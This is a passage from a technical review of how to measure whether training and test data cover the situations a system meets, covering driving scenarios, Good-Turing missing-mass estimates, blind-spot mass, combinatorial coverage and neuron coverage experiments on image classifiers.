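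When the method was applied to an internal dataset of about 1.6 million trajectories, the estimated ceiling kept rising slightly. The paper attributes this to occasional errors in the recordings, which may well be right, since tracking software sometimes produces impossible paths. But a real manoeuvre that occurs once in 100,000 trajectories would make the ceiling rise in the same way. A team that deleted all such outliers as errors would get a neater curve but might discard the scenarios it most needed.

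More data is also expensive. The 2023 paper uses expert estimates of €90 to label a ten-second scenario filmed by drone and €740 to label one recorded by a car's sensors. At those prices, 2,995 scenarios would cost about €270,000 from a drone or €2.2 million from a car.

### Densities of braking manoeuvres

In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) asked whether a dataset accurately shows how often different values occur for single activities such as braking. They left the completeness of scenario categories to future work, and compared that problem to how biologists estimate the number of species from a sample. The Good-Turing estimate also applies to species sampling.

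They used 60 hours of driving by 20 people, which contained about 2,800 braking manoeuvres, not counting full stops. Three numbers describe each manoeuvre: the average deceleration, the drop in speed and the final speed. The researchers placed a small bell-shaped bump on every data point and added the bumps together, which gives an estimated probability density f̂. If there are enough data, f̂ should be close to the true density f. They measured the gap by the expected squared difference between the two, summed over all possible values. Since nobody knows f, they approximated the gap from the data:

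estimated error = (h⁴/4) × ∫ (∇²f̂)² dx + 1 / ((2√π)ᵈ × n × hᵈ)

Here n is the number of manoeuvres, d the number of parameters and h the width of the bumps. The first term is the error from smoothing, which is larger where the density curves sharply (∇² measures the curvature). The second is the error from limited data, which shrinks as n grows. In a trial on artificial data with a known density, the estimate followed the true error closely and was always somewhat higher.

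About 800 real manoeuvres were enough to reduce the error to 0.003 if deceleration is independent of the other two parameters. If all three depend on one another, the researchers extrapolated that they would need about 28,000 manoeuvres, or roughly 600 hours of driving. They considered the independence assumption reasonable because the correlations were fairly low, but parameters with low correlation in ordinary braking could still be strongly related in emergencies.

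De Gelder and colleagues suggest an error of about 0.01 for studying normal driving and 0.001 for rare cases. Extending their two fitted curves to 0.001 gives about 54,000 manoeuvres with the independence assumption and almost 13 million without it. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond the data, so they are only rough estimates of how much data the rare cases require.

Even an error of 0.001 can hide a gap, because squaring makes small densities much smaller. Suppose one braking manoeuvre in a thousand is of a kind missing from the data, and these manoeuvres are spread evenly over one unit of volume in the rescaled parameters. Missing them would add only about 0.000001 to the error, a thousandth of the strictest threshold. De Gelder and colleagues recognise that someone who wants to know which values are possible, regardless of how likely they are, should estimate the range of the density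 instead.

### Trying to refute completeness

Glasmacher and colleagues (2024) combined data with a written argument to test whether their list of scenario types was complete. They divided the claim of completeness into smaller claims using goal structuring notation, a diagram format that engineers also use for safety cases. For each step in the argument, they stated a counter-hypothesis, such as "the basic interactions are incompletely defined", and looked for evidence that would confirm or refute it. They also proposed collecting objections from regulators, simulation engineers, customers and the public, and testing them in the same way.

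The argument divides a drive into stretches, such as an intersection, a roundabout or a length of straight road. Within each stretch, the traffic is described as basic interactions between the automated car and one other road user. An ontology generates these interactions by combining abstract properties of traffic, each with mutually exclusive options. If the properties are complete, the list contains every meaningful combination, including ones that nobody has recorded. This is an advantage over the clusters, which can only reflect traffic that the drone filmed.

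The researchers then used data to test whether the properties are complete. Using their rules, they found at least one basic interaction in every second of the inD recordings, as described earlier. They required each rule to describe what something is, rather than what it is not, so that the test could fail. A division into vehicles and non-vehicles, for instance, would fit any new object. The category "no leading vehicle", which raised time coverage of highD to 100%, has the same weakness.

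The test is still easier to pass than it sounds, because a second counts as covered if it contains any listed interaction, and the recordings contained more than four such interactions per trajectory. A second in which a cyclist did something unlisted would still count as covered if one car was following another nearby. Checking every pair of road users separately would catch more gaps.

The researchers also rebuilt the recorded trajectories from the parameters in their descriptions and found small deviations. They could not decide whether these were acceptable, because that depends on the system and would require simulation. They had assumed a generic system that responds only to the movements of other road users and has no difficulty perceiving them, so the test did not cover fog or darkness. The number of interaction types levelled off as they added data, but they concluded that judging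 whether it had levelled off enough would require the probability of each scenario and a required level of confidence, which the coupon calculation also needs.

### Rare scenarios and dangerous ones

All of these methods can put an upper limit on how common a missing scenario is likely to be. The coupon formula does so directly. The same reasoning applies to the inD test. If its trajectories were independent, an unlisted kind of event that would have left a gap occurs in fewer than one trajectory in 4,500, at 95% confidence. A flattened curve is evidence that more data from the same source would add little. These limits apply only to the recorded places and conditions, and only to differences that the description can capture.

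A scenario category whose frequency is within such a limit can still come up often. If a car's driving consists of successive three-second scenarios, a category with a frequency of one in 1,000 comes up about every 50 minutes. A category with a frequency of one in 100,000 comes up about every 83 hours, so a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would meet it about 12 times a day.

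Each limit also covers only one category, and there may be a great many unseen categories. Koopman (2018), an automated-vehicle safety specialist, gives an example in slides for a NASA workshop. Suppose a test fleet meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, engineers will see each kind about ten times in a billion miles of testing and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, they will see only 1% of the kinds in the same distance. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

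In the second case, a coupon test would pass. A billion miles is enough to find, with 95% confidence, any single kind of scenario that occurs more than about once per 333 million miles, and no kind is that common. The test result would be correct, but the fleet would still encounter almost as many surprises as before.

Frequency also does not measure harm. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that risk matters more than frequency in life-critical systems. Two unseen categories, a driver hesitating on a slip road and a lorry tyre lying across the lane at night, could each have a frequency of one in 100,000. The coupon formula requires the same number of scenarios for each, although missing the second could kill someone. To show that nothing dangerous is missing, a team would have to know how severe the unseen scenarios are and how the system would behave in them, and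 a record of ordinary traffic does not contain that information.

A familiar category can also hide a dangerous case, like the turning lorry in the junction tests. Koopman compares a pedestrian who rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker who holds up a portable one. A car should stop for both, but it can go once the pedestrian has crossed, whereas it must wait for the road worker to turn the sign. If a list puts both in one category, that category could look well covered even if the data contains no road workers.

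## Estimating how often a deployed system meets under-represented situations

The coupon test limits how common any single unseen scenario can be, but not how often a car will meet unseen scenarios of all kinds together. Statisticians call the combined probability of all unseen scenarios the missing mass:

missing mass = sum of pₛ over all scenarios with nₛ = 0

As before, pₛ is the probability of scenario s in operation and nₛ is its number of samples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the total pₛ of scenarios with no samples (nₛ = 0) to include scenarios with some samples but too few. The paper applies this measure to motion-sensor data and hospital records, and presents it as a general way to measure how well a dataset covers what a system will meet in use.

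### What scenarios seen once reveal

Their starting point is an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. The Good-Turing estimate is:

estimated missing mass = f₁ / N

The estimated probability that the next scenario a system meets is missing from the dataset is f₁/N, where f₁ is the number of scenarios that appear exactly once in the dataset and N is the number of samples. If 10,000 samples include 30 scenarios that appear once, the estimate is 30/10,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, about 3,000 of every million scenarios the system meets in operation would be missing from the dataset.

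The scenarios in the dataset can help estimate how often new ones will appear. If one sample is removed, its scenario is missing from the other 9,999 exactly when it appears only once in the full dataset. Repeating this check for every sample finds a missing scenario in 30 of 10,000 trials, so 0.3% is a reasonable forecast of the chance that the next sample contains a new scenario.

The probability that a given sample shows scenario s and no other sample does is pₛ(1 − pₛ)ᴺ⁻¹. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) points out that summing this over all scenarios gives the expected missing mass of a dataset with N − 1 samples. On average, the estimate is therefore exactly right for a dataset one sample smaller.

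The method doesn't require a list of scenarios, only a way to decide whether two samples show the same one. It also detects the problem that the coupon test missed in Koopman's example. With 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, a billion miles of testing would produce about 990 kinds that occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore 990 new surprises per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, which is the correct rate. If surprises were equally frequent overall but came in only 100 kinds, each kind would occur about ten times, so almost certainly none would occur just once and the estimate would be zero.

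A count of missing scenarios can give the opposite impression from the missing mass, as these two invented datasets show:

| Listed scenarios | Missing scenarios | Frequency of each missing one | Scenario coverage | Missing mass | Unseen encounters per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 60% | 0.04% | 400 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 in 20 | 95% | 5% | 50,000 |

The number of unseen scenario classes does not by itself show how often a car would meet one. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted simulated test drives into classes. One of its analyses found 175 classes, and the three most common occurred about 11,000 times each. Its most detailed analysis left 3,702 classes unseen, some of which may hardly ever occur.

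Software testers use the Good-Turing estimate in fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats each new kind of program behaviour as a new species. If no input has caused an error yet, the estimate is an upper bound on the remaining risk, because an error would be a new species. This bound is harder to justify for driving data, because a car can fail in a scenario it has handled many times, and traffic does not come from a known random process.

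### Counting scenarios with too few samples

One sample of a scenario is rarely enough to train or test a system. Pal and colleagues therefore set a threshold τ and define blind-spot mass as the total operational probability of all states (their word for scenarios) with fewer than τ samples.

blind-spot mass at τ = sum of pₛ over all states with nₛ < τ

This is one minus the share of operational probability covered, with τ as the required number of samples. If τ is 1, it is the missing mass. They calculate it in four steps:

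1. Divide everything the system may meet into states.
2. Count the samples in each state.
3. Estimate each state's probability as its share of the samples, nₛ/N.
4. Add up the estimated probabilities of the states with fewer than τ samples.

Step 3 gives every unseen state a probability of zero, so the result at τ = 1 is always zero, even if most of what the system will meet is missing from the data. Although the paper calls its method a Good-Turing framework, this step does not use the Good-Turing estimate.

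A true Good-Turing version exists. The estimated probability of all states seen exactly k times is (k + 1) × fₖ₊₁ / N, where fₖ₊₁ is the number of states seen k + 1 times. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, add these terms to cover all states seen at most a given number of times. For states with fewer than τ samples, the sum is:

(f₁ + 2f₂ + … + τf_τ) / N

This is simply the share of samples that belong to states seen τ times or fewer. The calculation by Pal and colleagues stops one term earlier, at states seen τ − 1 times. Suppose 10,000 samples include 30 states seen once and 15 seen twice. The two methods then give:

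| Threshold τ | Pal and colleagues' calculation | Good-Turing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The difference matters most at low thresholds, where a team is looking for what it has missed. At high thresholds the simple shares are usually adequate. *Besting Good–Turing* notes that they are more accurate than Good-Turing estimates for common items, so users have to choose a count at which to switch between them.

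### The link to accuracy

Pal and colleagues connect blind-spot mass, B, to a model's accuracy with this equation:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-sampled states + B × accuracy in under-sampled states

If B, the share of cases that fall outside well-sampled states, is 30%, and a detector is right 99% of the time in well-sampled states and 80% of the time in the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 80% = 93.3%. This equation is a weighted average, so it holds for any way of splitting the states into two groups, even an arbitrary one.

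The paper calls the result a "coverage-imposed ceiling" on accuracy and plots a ceiling that falls as τ rises. But raising τ only reclassifies some states as under-sampled; it doesn't change the model or its overall accuracy. Blind-spot mass (B) limits accuracy only if the model does worse in under-sampled states, and the paper does not report accuracy separately for under-sampled and other states. If a detector were right 99% of the time in both groups, B would have no effect on its accuracy.

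The accuracy data are also limited. In the paper's own sensor data, each version of the device had 55 test recordings, five per activity. This implies 11 activities, although the paper counts 12. With the 95% interval that the paper uses, even a perfect score on five recordings is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 57%.

### Experiments with motion sensors and hospital records

Pal and colleagues used three datasets:

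- **Wrist sensors.** An industry partner supplied 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities, such as walking, climbing stairs and falling.
- **PAMAP2.** This public dataset contains recordings from sensors on the hand, chest and ankle. They used two of its participants, which gave 1,533 five-second recordings of 14 activities.
- **MIMIC-IV.** They took 275 admissions from a public sample of this hospital database and defined the state as the first four characters of the main diagnosis code.

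For the wrist data, they first treated each activity as one state and set τ at 150. Walking reached this threshold with 307 recordings, but going upstairs (134), going downstairs (144), falling forwards (122) and falling backwards (122) fell short. These four activities alone account for 31% of the recordings.

They used PAMAP2 to test what happens when the states become more detailed. They divided each activity into six ranges of chest-sensor tilt, then divided those into three ranges of movement intensity. The number of states that occurred in the data rose from 14 to 44 and then to 78, so the average number of recordings per state fell from about 110 to 20. Blind-spot mass rose with each division, although the recordings were the same.

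For its main result, the paper divided the wrist data even more finely, by tilt and two measures of movement. At τ = 5, blind-spot mass was 94.9%, the same as in the hospital data. The paper concludes from this agreement that such gaps are a general property of deployed machine learning, whatever the field.

### How the choice of states determines the result

The agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears, because both figures depend on how finely the data is divided. A state below the threshold has at most four recordings, so there must be at least 397 such states to hold 94.9% of the 1,674 recordings. The paper does not give the number of ranges it used. If the original 12 activities were the only states, the figure could not have exceeded 3%.

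In the hospital data, 94.9% means that 261 of 275 admissions had a main diagnosis that appeared fewer than five times. The other 14 had at most two different diagnoses among them. So many rare diagnoses are expected with a few hundred patients and thousands of possible codes. Grouping the diagnoses into 20 broad classes would have kept blind-spot mass at τ = 5 at or below 28%.

The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how finely a team defines its scenarios, so the team can get almost any estimate from the same images. If it treats all pedestrian crossings as one scenario, no scenario is missing and the estimate is zero. If it describes each image by 20 conditions with three values each, nearly every image could be unique, and the estimate would approach 100%.

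Pal and colleagues correctly argue that merging states cannot increase blind-spot mass, so the value for a coarse division is a lower bound on the value for a finer one. But the finer division is not always more relevant to safety. Dividing street scenes by the number plate of the car ahead would make almost every scene unique without identifying any danger. Under the uniformity hypothesis, splitting a state is useful if the system may behave differently in the resulting parts.

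They also suggest reducing the number of states by removing differences that should not matter, for example by rescaling walking data so that fast and slow walkers look alike. This helps if the model receives the rescaled data. If the team merges the states only when calculating the score, the score improves but the model still has too few examples of slow walkers. A team should decide how to divide situations into states before it sees the estimate, and report the estimate at several levels of detail.

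### Samples that match operation

Both methods assume that the samples come from the same distribution as the situations in use. Samples in safety datasets usually don't, because teams deliberately collect extra examples of rare and dangerous events. In the wrist data, falls make up 15% of the recordings. If each recording lasts five seconds, that rate would mean a fall about every 34 seconds. For someone who wears the device 16 hours a day and falls once a month, the calculation overstates the probability of a fall by a factor of about 50,000.

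Curated data can also make the gap look too small. In the original pedestrian dataset, every scenario except dry daytime falls short of τ = 100. These three scenarios make up 100 of the 2,000 crossings, which gives a blind-spot mass of 5%, but they account for 30% of crossings on the roads in the example. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero because no scenario appears exactly once, but the true value is 3%, the share of crossings on rainy nights.

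A team with a curated dataset can take the sample counts from that dataset and estimate the probabilities from a separate, random sample of operation. It then checks what share of the operational sample belongs to scenarios with fewer than τ examples in the dataset. If 300 of 1,000 randomly chosen crossings belong to such scenarios, blind-spot mass is about 30%. This method doesn't need the Good-Turing formula and works however the team collected its training data.

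For cars, production vehicles could supply such a sample, and *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) models scenarios from fleets of them. It explains that manufacturers need these statistics because of ISO 21448, the standard for hazards caused by a system's functional limitations rather than by faults. The standard requires them to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to show through statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Missing mass covers only part of the second requirement, because it measures how often unknown scenarios occur, not how much harm they do. Pal and colleagues define a version with risk weights, but call their example weights illustrative.

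### Repeated samples, small samples and new conditions

The Good-Turing estimate requires independent samples, so consecutive video frames recorded in operation violate its assumptions. If every scenario lasts for ten frames in a row, none can appear exactly once, and the estimated probability of meeting an unseen scenario is zero, whatever the true probability. Pananjady and colleagues prove that when samples tend to repeat their neighbours, the estimate's error may never disappear, even with unlimited data.

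Their solution is to ignore a sample's neighbours when checking whether its scenario appears elsewhere. If 30 scenarios each occur in one run of ten frames and never again, all 300 frames now count as surprises, and the estimate is 300/10,000, or 3%. The team would get the same estimate by treating the 10,000 frames as 1,000 scenes, 30 of them unique.

The window size, which sets how many neighbours to ignore, can affect the estimate's error. In one simulation, each sample had a 50% chance of repeating the previous one. The ordinary estimate and a version with a window of four both stayed wrong as the data grew, but with a window of eight the error shrank. On passages from *A Tale of Two Cities*, all the windows tested performed about equally well, probably because a novel seldom repeats the same word immediately. PAMAP2 is closer to the simulation because its five-second recordings start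 every 2.5 seconds, so each shares half its data with the next.

Other recent improvements matter less in practice. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, calculate the exact bias of the Good-Turing estimate. For 10,000 samples, the bias is at most about 0.02 percentage points, and for missing mass it makes the estimate too high, which is the cautious direction. They found a formula with almost no bias, but its results vary too much between samples to be an improvement. They also used a search program to design an estimator for each dataset, which reduced the mean squared error to roughly 80% of Good-Turing's and so made the typical error only about a tenth smaller.

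Small samples are a greater concern. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. Three answers each have a meaning that appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 20%. One more or one fewer such answer would change it to 27% or 13%. The paper's correction moves uncertain estimates towards 50%. It raises the estimate from 20% to 20.4% in this example, where the paper sets the true value at 21%. In the paper's simulations, the correction was about as accurate as Good-Turing at estimating missing mass. With the same settings, it would raise the earlier 0.3% estimate to between 0.32% and 0.35%, and an estimate of zero would stay at zero.

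An estimate of zero therefore doesn't prove that nothing is missing. Mossel and Ohannessian show that no method can guarantee a small percentage error in the missing mass for every possible distribution. Their proof constructs two distributions that can produce identical samples, even though one has 40% more missing mass than the other. Any formula that uses only the sample would give the same estimate for both. An upper limit would suit a safety argument better than a single best estimate. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) derives limits that hold with high probability, but they depend on the true distribution, so a team would still need to make assumptions about it.

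Good-Turing works well for heavy-tailed distributions, in which many rare scenarios together have a substantial probability. If traffic is like this, a team can measure its missing mass fairly reliably but will struggle to reduce it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards before deployment may cost more than any company can afford.

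All of these estimates describe the conditions in which the team collected its samples. Pal and colleagues consider it an advantage that blind-spot mass, unlike methods that monitor for changes in the data, needs no observations from deployment. But a fleet that recorded 10,000 independent scenarios in a dry summer could correctly estimate its missing mass at 0.3% and then meet rain on 15% of its drives in autumn. If rain makes a scenario different for the system, the missing mass would then be at least 15%, and the team would not find out until it repeated the calculation with autumn data.

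## Image-classification experiments on whether coverage predicts errors

A gap in a dataset matters for safety only if the model makes more errors there. The fog and snow tests described earlier were consistent with a link between coverage and errors, but did not establish what caused the errors. Researchers have studied this link more closely with image classifiers, mostly small neural networks that sort pictures into classes. Some experiments test whether a training set with higher coverage produces a better model, and others test whether the model makes more errors on images that the training set does not cover.

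Both kinds of experiment should use datasets of the same size, because more training data usually improves a model regardless of what the data contain. The test images should also be equally difficult apart from the coverage gap, because a model can misclassify a blurred picture even if it was trained on many similar ones.

### Comparing two datasets

Combinatorial coverage of pairs is the pairwise coverage described earlier, with one image required per cell. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) extended it to compare two datasets, A and B:

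set-difference coverage of A against B = (pairs in A that are missing from B) / (pairs in A)

Despite the name, a high value means poor coverage. The value is 0 if B contains every pair in A and 1 if B contains none of them.

Take the earlier example with 12 possible pairs: day or night, dry or rainy, and a pedestrian in light or dark clothing.

- **Training set:** (day, dry, light), (day, rainy, dark), (night, dry, dark)
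- **Test set:** (day, dry, light), (night, rainy, dark)

The training set contains nine of the 12 pairs, so its combinatorial coverage is 75%. The test set contains six pairs, of which only night with rain is missing from the training set. The set difference, which measures how much of the test set the training data fail to cover, is therefore 1/6, or 17%. The reverse set difference is 44%, because four of the nine training pairs are missing from the test set, but it does not measure whether the training data cover the test set.

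### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, applied this measure to MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They took 1,000 images of each digit and made copies rotated by 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 degrees. They described every image by four factors:

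- the digit, from 0 to 9
- whether the digit has a closed loop, which they assigned to 0, 6, 8 and 9
- the average pixel value, in four bins
- the image's region on a map with 25 squares

The map came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, trained on unrotated digits. Only the region depends much on rotation. Initial experiments without it showed no correlation between coverage and error.

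They then trained a classifier on 9,000 unrotated images and tested it at each angle.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Unrotated pairs missing from the rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from the unrotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

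The last column measures whether the training data cover the test images, and it hardly follows accuracy. It is 7% at 15, 60 and 75 degrees, where the classifier's accuracy was 95%, 27% and 20%. Cody and colleagues conclude that coverage correlates with test error. The third column does rise steadily as accuracy falls, but it measures how much of the training data is absent from the test set.

All the rotated test sets have 10,000 images, so the fall in accuracy is due to rotation, not size. Rotation also changes the coverage figures. With only seven angles, any quantity that rises with rotation would correlate with error, including the angle itself. The errors probably come from gaps in the training data, since another network trained on digits rotated by 15 degrees recognised such digits 99% of the time. However, it is uncertain whether the coverage figure measures those gaps.

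### Uncovered test images

A second comparison keeps the angle fixed. Cody and colleagues called an image uncovered if at least one of its six pairs was missing from the unrotated data. The last column below is calculated from their figures. It leaves out 75 degrees because the printed counts for that angle add up to 10,090 images instead of 10,000.

| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy | Uncovered images | Accuracy | Share of all errors on covered images |
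|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% | 93% |
| 30° | 9,625 | 76% | 375 | 51% | 93% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% | 75% |
| 60° | 7,874 | 31% | 2,126 | 10% | 74% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% | 65% |

At every angle, the classifier did much worse on uncovered images, so selecting uncovered images can produce a difficult test set. This is the study's best evidence for coverage. But most errors were on covered images. At a rotation of 30 degrees, a team that checked only uncovered images would miss more than nine in ten errors.

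The comparison does not adjust for the digit, which is one of the factors. If some digits are harder to recognise when rotated and also have more missing pairs, the digit could explain part of the difference. Calculating the pairs also requires the correct label, so a system in use could not rely on this version of the measure for a warning about a new image.

Cody and colleagues also tried a looser definition, in which an image is uncovered if its region of the map contains any uncovered image. At 45 degrees, the accuracy gap shrank, with 55% on covered images and 39% on uncovered ones. At 90 degrees it reversed, with 14% on covered images and 18% on uncovered ones. Pairs therefore identified difficult images better than regions alone did.

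### Training sets with more angles

Cody and colleagues tested whether coverage improves training by comparing two classifiers on 30,000 images rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees. One had trained on 9,000 images at 15 degrees, and the other on 4,000 images at each of 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Based on their figures, the first classifier was about 73% accurate overall and the second about 85%.

The second training set is a third larger than the first and includes images at 30 degrees, one of the test angles, so the comparison controls for neither training-set size nor exposure to the test angles. The study had 10,000 images per angle and tested on 10,000 at 30 degrees, so the 4,000 training images at that angle were apparently also in the test set. The share of test pairs missing from training fell only from 7.8% to 7.0%, while the number of uncovered test images fell from 1,337 to 232. A fairer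 experiment would use equally large training sets and test both classifiers on angles that neither had seen.

Cody and colleagues also used coverage to choose extra training images for adapting the classifier trained on unrotated images to rotations of 60, 75 and 90 degrees. Training only on uncovered images did not improve the results. Mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. The researchers suggest that such images are edge cases, which distort the classifier's boundaries between digits. Images chosen by the looser definition helped, but they seem to have been added to the random sample, so part of the gain may come from having more images.

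### Correct and incorrect answers in six datasets

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, built on earlier evidence that coverage's usefulness depends heavily on the dataset. They used six public datasets of tables instead of images, on subjects such as wine, rice grains and breast cancer. For each dataset, they trained three kinds of classifier on 80% of the rows and split the remaining rows by whether the classifier got them right. They then calculated what share of the training combinations was missing from each group. A large difference between the groups would mean that coverage helps predict errors.

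Cody and Freeman tried to reduce the dependence on the dataset with metric learning, which transforms the data so that rows of the same class move closer together and rows of different classes move apart. They divided each dimension of the transformed data into five bins and counted combinations of two, three and four values. At least one of three metric-learning methods increased the difference in 10 of the 18 cases (six datasets, three sizes of combination). In the other eight cases, the best method made no significant change in five and reduced the difference in three, all with the rice data. They concede that much of the dependence on the dataset remains.

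These results are somewhat biased towards metric learning, because each one comes from the best of three methods. The methods also learned from the whole dataset, including the test rows and their labels, which a team trying to anticipate errors would not have.

Group size is a more serious problem. The rice data have 3,810 rows, and a classifier with 88% accuracy gets about 671 of the 762 test rows right and 91 wrong. If a combination occurs in 1% of rows, a random group of 91 rows would miss it 40% of the time, while a random group of 671 would almost never do so. The misclassified rows would therefore lack more of the combinations in the training data than the correctly classified rows, even if the errors were random.

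This effect would grow with accuracy, because accurate classifiers give fewer wrong answers. Cody and Freeman found that pattern and interpreted it as a better ability to anticipate errors. The only case with almost no difference was a decision tree on the yeast data. Its accuracy was 48%, so the groups of correct and wrong answers were nearly the same size. Comparing the wrong answers with an equal number of randomly chosen correct ones would show how much of the relation remains.

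### Choosing the same number of rows

In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) ran a better-controlled test of whether coverage helps to choose training data. They compared methods for choosing which unlabelled rows to label. Each method chose the same number of rows from the same pool, and they tested every resulting model on the same rows, so training-set size and test difficulty were constant. The six datasets were again tables, including chess positions and car ratings.

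The coverage method chose the rows with the most missing combinations. Another method multiplied this coverage score by the model's uncertainty about each row. Methods that needed a model to choose rows used a random forest, and the researchers then also trained a decision tree and a support vector machine (SVM) on the chosen rows. The table shows median performance across the datasets, on a scale that makes the datasets comparable and where higher is better.

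| How the method chose rows | Random forest | Decision tree | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Coverage | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Coverage × uncertainty | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Coverage alone did worse than random choice for two of the three models. Combining coverage with uncertainty did better than either score alone, and was the best of the seven methods tested for the decision tree and the SVM. But the scale exaggerates the differences. Where switching to a new model improved performance by at least 5%, the combined method beat random choice by 0.1% to 6.3%, while coverage alone ranged from 2.0% worse than random choice to 1.5% better.

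These results suggest that an empty cell is a weak reason to collect an example unless the model's predictions for that combination are also uncertain. The model may already classify some missing combinations correctly, and others may be too unusual to improve it much.

### Test sets balanced inside a model's feature space

A team can look at how the model arranges the images instead of listing conditions. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2019) uses a network's feature space, the set of numbers it computes for each image shortly before choosing a class. The paper measures how evenly test images are spread over the classes, how many lie near the centre of their class, and how many lie near a boundary between classes. High-scoring networks placed most of the standard test images of digits and house numbers near the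 centres, so those tests contained few borderline cases.

Mani and colleagues then generated test sets with different mixtures of central and boundary points. They report that some models with high accuracy on the standard tests lost "more than 70%". The figures fit a loss in percentage points, as these examples with 1,000 generated points show:

| Network and image type | Standard test | Half central, half boundary | Loss in points | All central |
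|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, digits | 99.6% | 55.2% | 44 | 100% |
| VGG-19, digits | 99.6% | 27.1% | 72 | 43.6% |
| VGG-19, clothing | 93.1% | 36.5% | 57 | 62.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 92.4% | 9.7% | 83 | 9.7% |

Test sets of 100 and 1,000 points gave similar results. Difficulty varied, because boundary points are by definition points the network is unsure about. Using only boundary points reduced accuracy on the ten-class datasets to about 10%, the same as guessing.

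A loss of this size is less alarming than it would be on photographs, because Mani and colleagues generated the test points by altering numbers in the feature space. They acknowledge that some of these points may not correspond to any valid image, and that points near a boundary can look confusing to a person. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 recognised 92% of the real images but only about 10% of the generated points near the class centres, which should have been the easiest. Mani and colleagues attribute this to poor image quality, but the network did well on the real images, so the method of generating points is probably at fault.

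### Coverage of neurons

Other researchers measure coverage by what happens inside the network during a test. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, by analogy with code coverage:

neuron coverage = (neurons that at least one test image activates) / (all neurons)

A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage depends on the network as well as the data. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, the same 10,000 test digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Coverage also depends on the threshold. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, found that one small network's neuron coverage was 100% with a threshold of 0 and 24% with a threshold of 0.75.

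*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports finding new misbehaviour in rare cases even after tests had covered every neuron. DeepGauge, a family of finer measures, divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) criticises such measures, mainly for their limited correlation with robustness.

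Usman and colleagues compared 14 versions of these measures on test sets of equal size. In one experiment, each set had 800 images from one to ten digit classes. The network's accuracy stayed between about 96% and 97.5%, so the sets were about equally difficult. Eleven of the measures were highest for sets with all ten digits, as they should be. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 was 100% even when every image showed the same digit.

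In another experiment, they planted a fault by adding a small white square to 600 training images so that the network would learn to read any digit with such a square as a 7. They then put the square on up to 100 of 1,000 test images. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 89.6%, and five of the finer measures rose, but no version of the original neuron coverage did.

The finer measures also tend to rise when a test contains adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the network, but this does not mean they detect ordinary mistakes. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites several studies that found a positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors with adversarial images, but no significant correlation with natural images.

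Coverage may still help find faults that other methods miss. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) re-examined earlier work in which coverage-driven testing found fewer defects than gradient-based methods, which alter an image based on how sensitive the network is to changes in it. It found that retraining with gradient-based methods could not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing uncovered.

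Neuron coverage also cannot detect gaps in the training data. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set with high neuron coverage may share the training set's biases. A network that never saw fog may have no neurons that respond to it, so a test set without fog could activate every neuron.

### Inputs and neurons as different measures

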